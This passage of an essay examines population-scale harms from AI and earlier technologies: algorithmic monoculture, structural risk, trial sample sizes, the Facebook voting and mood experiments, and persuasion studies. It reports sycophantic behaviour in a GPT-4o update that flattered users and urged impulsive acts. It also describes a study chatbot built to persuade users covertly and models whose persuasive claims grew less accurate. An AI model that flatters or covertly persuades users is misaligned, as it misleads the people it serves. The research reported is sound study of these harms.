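where U(first) is the expected quality of the person a firm hires when it uses a recruiter and chooses first, and U(second, after algorithm) is the quality when it uses a recruiter and chooses second, after a rival with the algorithm. But a firm that chooses second does better if its rival used a recruiter, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best person behind. Therefore

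W(both recruiters) = U(first) + U(second, after recruiter) > W(both algorithm)

Both firms will adopt a slightly better algorithm, even though they end up worse off when both use it. The proof relies on the assumptions that firms prefer an independent opinion and a weaker rival.

The theorem shows that such algorithms exist, but a good enough algorithm avoids the loss. In the three-applicant example, the loss disappears once the algorithm identifies the outstanding applicant more than 75% of the time. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the people hired when firms choose freely are together worth at least half of the best achievable total. They find this reassuring, but the guarantee still allows up to half of that total to be lost, and it requires every source of advice to be right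 more often than wrong about which of two candidates is better. If rankings can be arbitrarily biased, there is no limit on the loss.

A shared algorithm could also pool many independent opinions. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that a pooled algorithm selected the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They doubt that pooling is always practical, since it could require asking every hiring manager for an opinion, and the algorithm was meant to save that work.

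Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to be that sharing one algorithm can hinder learning. If everyone follows one algorithm that recommends whatever looks best so far, a good restaurant with a few unlucky early reviews may never get another customer. Separate algorithms would give it several independent chances. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to misjudge which of two options is better. But large platforms already deliberately show some less promising results, and users who ignore the recommendations help everyone else learn.

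Markets may also react. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), prices, capacities and ratings changed in response to the algorithms' choices. Those choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether they stayed that way depended on the market's institutions.

### Harm without accident or misuse

The two hiring firms make themselves worse off without anyone making a mistake or meaning harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that countries can do the same. At the time, analysts usually divided risks from AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective. A technology can change people's incentives or circumstances so that harm becomes more likely, even if the technology works as intended and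 nobody abuses it.

Their historical example is the railway before the First World War. Armies planned to mobilise by train on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, this helped start and widen the war, although the trains ran as their designers intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. A possible modern equivalent is AI that helps one country locate another's missiles and submarines. The other country might then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if neither side had put AI in a weapon.

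Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is to imagine that one person had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have greatly reduced the risk, it makes sense to focus on that person. If the risk would have stayed much the same, the cause lies in the situation. They write that it may be more useful to ask why a slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche.

They apply this to the Uber car that killed a pedestrian pushing her bicycle across a road in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

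The Uber case also shows why structural risk is a weak category. One engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on could have saved the pedestrian's life, so the crash was an accident with structural causes, as many accidents are. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. It is more useful to ask about the structural causes of any harm than to put some harms in a separate category.

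Competition can make products safer when buyers value safety. Parents pay extra for safe car seats, so manufacturers compete to sell them. This incentive weakens when the people at risk aren't the people paying. Kolt, in a 2024 law review article on large-scale risks from AI, argues that companies building AI systems are unlikely to bear the cost of widespread social harm, and so have little incentive to prevent it. Economists call such harm an externality. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that a technology can also change what everyone else has reason to do. Students, for example, may stay on a social network that they would prefer nobody used.

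### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early in a technology's life, a government could change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol was one of Collingridge's cases. Lead allowed car makers to build engines with higher compression, which needed high-octane fuel, and refiners invested in supplying it. By then, removing lead from all petrol meant changing engines, refineries and the cars already on the road, even though leaving it out of a single litre was no harder than before.

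The dilemma is worse for population effects than for ordinary defects. A badly designed chest of drawers can tip over in the first house that has one, but an effect that depends on total use can't appear until total use is large, which is also when withdrawing the product is hardest. For example, Critch and Russell's fictional advice chatbot passed its six-month trial because the trial didn't include whole groups of friends.

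But leaded petrol also counts against Collingridge's dilemma. Public health experts warned about it in the 1920s, when the fuel was new, and American companies went on selling it for decades, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. Governments eventually banned it, which shows that late control was slow but possible. The dilemma is also a poor guide to which technologies to restrain, because a government that can't foresee harms can't tell harmful inventions from harmless ones.

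Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that are easy to reverse. A company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, but it can't so easily make employers rebuild the teams they have cut or restore the homework that schools have dropped.

### Accidents built into the system

Some failures happen too fast for anyone to reverse them. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't expect and operators can't readily understand. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene. Several small faults, each manageable by itself, can then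 combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system works, not because they are frequent.

Extra safety devices may not solve the problem, since each adds another part that can interact with the rest. Management can't easily solve it either, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organisation can't fully have both.

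The flash crash of 2010, when many companies' trading algorithms reacted to one another within minutes, has both properties. Adding up the harm each algorithm would have done alone understates the total, because most of the harm came from their interaction.

Perrow's theory is difficult to test. No period of safe operation can refute a prediction that an accident will happen eventually, and there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which seem to be both complex and tightly coupled yet have few disasters. Many famous disasters don't fit the theory either. Perrow did not count the loss of the Challenger space shuttle as a normal accident, because engineers had warned that its seals might fail in the cold and managers launched it anyway.

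### Cars and antibiotics do this too

One objection is that societal-scale technologies don't need a category of their own, since nearly all these arguments came from, or apply to, technologies much older than chatbots. Cars endanger people who don't drive and pollute the air they breathe. Each course of antibiotics gives resistant bacteria an advantage, so a drug that is safe for the patient can make infections harder to treat in people who never took it. Governments have dealt with such effects through prescriptions, emission limits, taxes and traffic laws, adding rules as problems appeared. Any popular technology affects people who don't use it to some extent. A chatbot would then differ only in degree from an ordinary product such as a chest of drawers, and a special category might only give governments an excuse to restrict useful inventions.

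In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as exceptional. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that AI affects society through its use, not its invention, and that use spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change their habits. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

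They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. The health software company Epic built a model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly "predicting" a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators reason to be cautious.

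If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society has time to watch and respond. They cite the flash crash, after which markets added circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too sharply. In Perrow's terms, this loosened the coupling without a ban on trading algorithms. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience overall. They also argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its harms, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies.

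Cars and antibiotics suggest that population harm is an old problem that needed remedies beyond product safety long before AI. Evidence that an antibiotic cures patients is little help in predicting resistance, which depends on how much of the drug everyone takes. Likewise, a heavy car can pass every safety test and still endanger other drivers. A difference of degree can justify different rules, as it does for driving after a glass of wine and driving after a bottle of spirits.

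Evidence on speed has moved against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose usage figures are from August 2024. ChatGPT search's monthly users in the EU have since grown by about a third from one six-month period to the next. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right about entry-level hiring, a measurable effect on young workers appeared within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that user counts don't measure how much people use ChatGPT search, and that they had already acknowledged heavy job losses among translators and copywriters. Even so, their forecast of "decades" looks much less safe than it did when they wrote.

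Slow adoption would not necessarily help. Refiners and car makers came to depend on leaded petrol although it spread over decades. If a thousand hospitals take ten years to adopt the same model, one bad update can still reach all of them on the same day.

Resilience is also compatible with controls on developers, and Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue for both in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They divide the route to harm into five steps: developers create a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and wider damage results. Controls on developers act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. For example, a government could deter AI-generated election propaganda by making election interference a crime, help voters recognise fakes, and in extreme cases rerun an election.

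Bernardi and colleagues want more adaptation mainly because controls on developers become less practical as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, by one estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3 by 2024. Rules can be applied to a handful of large companies, but Bernardi and colleagues think rules that eventually reach individual citizens would be impractical and undesirable.

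A society can adapt only to harms it notices, and Rose's example of the smokers implies that it may not notice one that affects everybody slightly. Adaptation can also burden people who never chose the technology. For example, teachers who redesign every assignment because their pupils use ChatGPT get no payment from OpenAI for the extra work.

None of the theories in this section depends on AI being unusual. Rose's argument requires only that many people be exposed, and the lender example applies equally to a simple credit-scoring formula. AI does make correlated failure more likely, because identical copies of a model repeat a mistake more consistently than loan officers who share a handbook. The structural risk argument requires incentives that a technology can change, Collingridge's requires dependence on a technology, and Perrow's requires complexity and speed. All of these conditions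 existed before computers were widely used.

Two stronger claims hold only if AI is unusual. The first is that it will spread faster than institutions can adjust, and the second is that people could lose control of it before adaptation can work. Anyone who uses either one to argue that governments should have to approve AI models before release needs evidence about AI itself, because the histories of railways and leaded petrol can't establish either claim.

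## Controlled experiments on users, groups and markets

A randomised trial assigns a technology by chance, so if users and non-users later differ by more than luck would explain, the technology is probably the cause. Observational work, such as the study of entry-level hiring, lacks this advantage. Trials are good at measuring what a product does to the person using it, but they measure effects on a population well only if they include enough people and those people don't affect one another.

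### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 1.0% of people suffer a serious depressive episode in a given period, and a chatbot raises this to 1.1%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match the 5% and the 80%. With these rates,

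n = 7.85 × (0.009900 + 0.010879) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000

Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of serious depression from 1.0% to 1.1%. In a trial with 2,000 people in each group, we would expect 20 cases without the chatbot and 22 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial would reliably detect the harm only if the chatbot roughly doubled the rate. Yet if a billion people used the chatbot, that 0.1-point increase would mean a million more people with serious depression.

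Halving the difference between two rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting a rise from 1.00% to 1.05% would take about 637,000 people per group, which few academics can recruit. A company with hundreds of millions of users can assign that many at random by changing a setting. This makes it the organisation best placed to find the harm, though it also has the most to lose from doing so.

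### When users affect one another

Interference occurs when giving a technology to one person changes the outcome for another, and a bigger sample doesn't solve it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and researchers give a random half of them a chatbot that improves their applications. Of the 500 applicants with the chatbot, 60 (12%) get a job, compared with 40 (8%) of the 500 without it. The chatbot seems to raise an applicant's chances by half, but it has only moved ten jobs from one group to the other. If all 1,000 applicants use it, there are still only 100 jobs, and everyone has the same 10% chance as before.

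Write Y(own use, share of others using it) for a person's chance of a job. The trial measures

Y(1, ½) − Y(0, ½) = 12% − 8% = 4 points

but a government deciding whether to allow the chatbot needs to know

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 10% − 10% = 0

Interference can also make an effect look too small. If a vaccine protects the unvaccinated people around each recipient, infection rates in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups move closer together, and the trial underestimates the vaccine's effect.

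Researchers can reduce the problem by randomising whole groups, such as schools, so that most of the people a pupil deals with are in the same condition. Some of the problem remains, because pupils have friends at other schools. The trial also needs more pupils, because those at the same school resemble each other and each extra one adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members are. With 1,000 pupils per school and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, and the depression trial would need around 1,800 schools in each condition. Researchers can't use this method to measure effects on a national election or labour market, because a country has only one of each.

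### The Facebook voting experiment

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on every adult in the United States who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections. About 60 million users saw a message urging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,044 saw the message without the pictures, and a control group of 613,096 saw no message.

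The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than the control group, while the message without faces made no difference. The estimate was rough despite the large sample, partly because the control group was only 1% of it. The standard error of 0.17 points implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.72.

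The message also affected people through their friends. For each close friend who saw it, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues identified close friends by how often they interacted on the site, and the average user had about ten. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends.

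This is interference on a large scale. Nearly everyone in the control group had friends who saw the message, so comparing that group with the treated users measures only the direct effect and misses about four-fifths of the extra votes. The indirect estimate is less certain because the 0.224-point effect was only slightly outside the range that chance alone would produce, and the researchers then multiplied it across millions of friendships.

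*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes how they repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. The direct effect was 0.24 points after they adjusted for past voting, and they couldn't distinguish it from zero without that adjustment. Their estimate of votes gained directly rose to 90,000 because Facebook had more users, while their estimate of votes gained through friends fell to 180,000. A message's direct effect on the electorate can therefore grow even as its effect on each person shrinks.

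Higher turnout is usually welcome, but a company that showed a get-out-the-vote message mainly to one party's supporters could decide an election as close as Florida's in 2000. George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

### Emotional contagion and consent

A second Facebook experiment caused far more anger. For a week in January 2012, the company hid some posts from the feeds of 689,003 randomly chosen users. Some users saw fewer positive posts, others saw fewer negative ones, and control groups lost a similar share of posts at random (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Software then counted the positive and negative words in users' own posts.

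When Facebook hid positive posts, users' positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in every thousand, and their negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Kramer and colleagues argued that even their smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

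Their multiplication follows the logic of Rose's prevention paradox, but it's unclear whether they are multiplying a change in mood or only a change in what people write. Someone whose friends seem to be having a bad week may keep cheerful news to themselves without feeling any worse. The experiment also showed only that friends' posts slightly changed what a user wrote, not whether that user's posts then changed anyone else's. It is good evidence of a tiny effect on individuals' writing, but weak evidence about the mood of a population.

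Kramer and colleagues treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell, Guillory and Hancock's university, decided that the study fell outside its ethics programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected to the lack of any further consent and of meaningful outside review. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow the US rules on human research subjects, but that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* reports Kramer's reply that the benefits of the research "may not have justified all of this anxiety".

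The critics had a fair complaint, but Facebook could have made the same change as an ordinary product test and published nothing. Asking users for consent would not have been enough, since users can't consent for their friends, and most of the voting experiment's effect came through them. Lubin and Gilbert want companies to build randomised trials of harm into product development, starting with mental health and social trust. Such trials would need a better way to handle consent, and if they only compared one user with another, they would miss effects that reach both.

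### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Many people say they use social media because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this on more than 1,000 US college students in the summer of 2023. They call a product a trap when people choose to use it but would be better off if nobody did.

The researchers first asked students who used TikTok or Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. To encourage honest answers, a computer would make a random offer to a student chosen by lot. If the offer exceeded the student's stated minimum, the student would deactivate and receive the full offer. Otherwise, the student would keep the account and receive nothing. Overstating the minimum couldn't raise the payment, but it could make the student miss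 an offer worth accepting.

Next, users named their price for deactivating, assuming the researchers had also asked all other participating students at their university to deactivate. Finally, they chose whether all of these students, including themselves, should deactivate, and said how much they would pay for this or need to be paid to accept it. Students who didn't use the app answered a version of the last question.

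| Average answer, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| User leaves after all the others have been asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaves, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone leaves, according to non-users | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

The answers imply how much it hurts to be left out. If a user's well-being is zero when nobody on campus has TikTok, it is −$24 when everyone does, because the user would pay $24 to end that situation. Being the only one to leave lowers it by another $55, to −$79. A student whose friends use TikTok is therefore better off using it too, even though the student would rather nobody did. An economist who saw only the $55 would conclude that TikTok benefits its users.

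An agreement among users to quit TikTok might not last. Users still wanted to be paid $39 to leave after everyone else had been asked to, so each would be tempted to go back. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students might enjoy being among the few with access.

The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. On TikTok, 60% of users would pay for everyone to leave, compared with 46% on Instagram, where the median user would have wanted about $10 to accept everyone leaving. Students placed a positive value on map apps even when asked about everyone losing them, so general hostility to phones or technology companies doesn't explain the results.

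But only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those most attached to the apps may have refused. The mass deactivation also never happened. The researchers had told students it could go ahead if they recruited two-thirds of a university, which they admit came close to deception, and they didn't reach that share anywhere. The dollar amounts therefore reflect how students expected to feel. When asked a simpler question, whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, whereas the dollar amounts had ranked the two apps the other way round. Many students probably are in a trap, but the exact sums deserve little weight.

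In a later policy paper, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, and argue for restricting design features that exploit it. They note that children and older adults may differ from students.

How much people value other apps after giving one up also depends on whether everyone else gives it up too. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 TikTok users aged 18 to 27 in January 2025, days before a US ban on the app was due. When only the respondent had to give up TikTok, about as many valued the messaging app Snapchat more as valued it less. Under a ban affecting everyone, those who valued Snapchat more outnumbered those who valued it less by 14.8 percentage points. For Instagram, the gap was 13.9 points when only the respondent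 gave up TikTok and 48.1 points under a ban.

In a separate challenge, more than 800 University of Chicago undergraduates limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 more minutes on other social apps. In earlier studies that removed an app from one person at a time, the increase was 0.9 to 4.1 minutes. The challenge had no randomised control group, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it's right, a trial on individuals would overestimate how much a ban would reduce social media use, and the app students moved to next might be another trap.

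### Better stories that resemble each other

A technology can also improve each person's work while making the work as a whole less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A third wrote alone, a third could request one story idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

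Writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable the story was. Writers who scored low on a word test of creativity gained most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser then measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, using a numerical representation of its meaning. Stories by writers offered one idea were 0.87 points closer on a 100-point scale, about 11% of the range among unaided stories. With five ideas, the increase was about 9% of that range.

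Raters judged the individual stories more novel, even though the stories became more alike. A company that tested its writing assistant by asking readers about individual stories would see only the improvement. However, the loss of variety is small, and the experiment's design may exaggerate it because every writer got ideas from the same model. In a real market, people can choose between several models, and publishers might pay more for stories that stand out. But repetition could matter more in a market if writers learn from each other's AI-assisted work. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, concludes that AI can both raise the quality of creative work and make it more alike.

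### Persuasion in a survey and in daily life

The largest experiments on AI and populations concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. In one of the experiments, 36 to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

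Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A separate study in *Nature* found effects on support for candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

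*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour as well as opinions, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than skilled humans. But most such experiments measure only the effect of a persuasive conversation on people who have one. In the *Nature* study, participants even knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. Predicting the effect on an electorate also requires knowing how often people have such conversations.

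For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some voters had a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary version, and some of this second group finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

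The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points in a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month.

The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade anyone. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, yet after five weeks only a third of those with the covert version had come across basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the site, and by the end 60% had. But lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation for the small effect, and a passing remark apparently also persuades much less than an argument. If the chatbot had no effect on people who never saw the subject, its effect on those who did was about 0.034 / 0.60, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is only a sixth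 of the effect of one open conversation.

This is reassuring for an individual, and it shows that multiplying a survey experiment's result by the number of chatbot users would greatly exaggerate the effect on a population. It is less reassuring for an electorate, because a one-point shift among 100 million voters would be a million votes. The experiment can't establish whether such a shift is real, because its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Detecting a one-point shift reliably would take about 37,000 people, by the same reasoning as in the depression example.

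Velez and colleagues conclude that, to have a meaningful effect, a company would need to persuade people openly, which regulators and customers could more easily notice. That seems right for subjects people seldom raise. It is less convincing for someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for, since the question gives a covert chatbot an opportunity to persuade them.

The experiment also assigned the covert chatbot to individuals, so it can't show what would happen if a company used it on everyone. Friends might repeat its arguments to each other, just as they spread the urge to vote in 2010. Somebody might also notice what the chatbot was doing. When the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball in May 2025, the behavior was obvious to its users.

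## Observation of systems in wide use

Some effects, unlike Grok's remarks about South Africa, can't be seen in a single conversation. They appear only when researchers examine millions of conversations or compare whole communities before and after a technology arrives. These studies can cover far more people than a trial, and they include effects that pass from one person to another. But without random assignment, it is harder to know what the technology caused.

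### A million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so the first group included about 560,000 people and the other two about 1.2 million each, with some people in more than one group.

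A trial of 2,000 users would typically include only one or two people with signs of psychosis or mania and about three with signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult, but it can only test for problems it has thought of. Its standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to those tests for future models only with the October announcement, almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

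The estimates are rough, because detecting anything this rare means accepting false alarms. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors alone would add 400,000 people to the count. The system also misses some people who are in danger. OpenAI warned that the figures could change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

Even a perfect count would not show how many of these crises ChatGPT caused. Among 800 million people, many would be suicidal in any given week even if chatbots didn't exist, and some of them now tell a chatbot about it. The 0.15% figure is consistent with ChatGPT having harmed those users, helped them or had no effect. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't isolate ChatGPT's effect either, since lonely or distressed people may be more likely to start using it. The share could even rise for a good reason,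 if people became more willing to ask for help.

How the chatbot responds matters more than how many people confide in it, but the published figures on its responses are less informative. OpenAI estimated that recent changes had cut unsatisfactory responses to suicidal users by 65%, but did not give the starting rate. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. The 9% failure rate should not be applied to 1.2 million people, because OpenAI picked those conversations to make the model fail. The clinicians who judged responses also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

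### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but it made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

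OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

The updated model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the users' response. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

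More users in the A/B test would not have helped much. The test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, so a more flattering model could score better in both training and testing. A few hundred conversations might have been enough to reveal the problem if somebody had measured flattery in them. Sycophancy is a fault in each conversation, so in that respect the update is more like a badly designed chest of drawers than leaded petrol. Scale affected how many people encountered the fault before anyone fixed it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

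OpenAI judged the update harmful from what the model wrote. It published no count of people who quit a job, stopped taking medicine or fell out with a relative because of the update, and such a count would be difficult after four days of use. The company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to let behaviour problems block future releases, even when the ratings look good.

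### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

A gradual release can give researchers something close to an experiment. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when anyone could join. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates when Facebook reached 775 US colleges to 17 waves of a national survey of students' health.

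Colleges that got Facebook early were different from those that got it late, and students' mental health was changing everywhere. To deal with both problems, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, at colleges that got Facebook) − (after − before, at colleges still waiting)

Suppose the depression rate rose from 25% to 28% at colleges that got Facebook, and from 22% to 23% over the same months at colleges that did not have it yet. The estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 percentage points. Subtracting one change from the other removes the permanent gap between the two groups of colleges and any change that affected both equally.

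Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%, and is about 22% as large as the effect of losing a job. At a college with 10,000 students, that rise would mean 200 more students with depression.

The harm was greatest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics already put them at risk of mental illness. It was also especially large among students who lived off campus, were poorer or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. The researchers think Facebook made it easier for students to compare their social lives unfavourably with other people's. In support of this, they found that students' beliefs about how much their peers drank changed after Facebook arrived, while their beliefs about peers' use of other drugs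 did not. Drinking was a common subject on Facebook at the time.

An experiment with about 7,500 students per group could detect a rise from 25% to 27%, by the formula used earlier for the depression trial. But students with and without accounts could affect each other, which could distort the result. The roll-out study compares whole colleges, so its estimate includes the effect on students who never joined but whose friends began arranging parties on Facebook.

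The method depends on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed the same trend at both groups of colleges, which nobody can observe. Braghieri and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. The effect seemed to grow with the length of exposure, up to two and a half years.

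Other limits are harder to remove. Students reported their own symptoms, and the Facebook of 2004 had no news pages. People might also learn over time to use it less harmfully. The researchers calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, but this estimate relies on what they call "relatively strong assumptions" and deserves much less weight than the 2 points. They did not weigh the harm against benefits such as keeping in touch with distant friends.

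As Facebook grew, it happened to open to colleges at different times, which let researchers compare colleges that had access with those still waiting. ChatGPT opened to the general public in November 2022, so researchers had no similar group of places without access. A company could create one by releasing a major feature in some regions first and letting outsiders study the difference.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

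People can at least choose among several chatbots. That protects them from any one model's errors only if the models fail on different questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong answers. On another set, answered by 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when different companies had built them. The second pattern suggests that models may become less varied as they improve.

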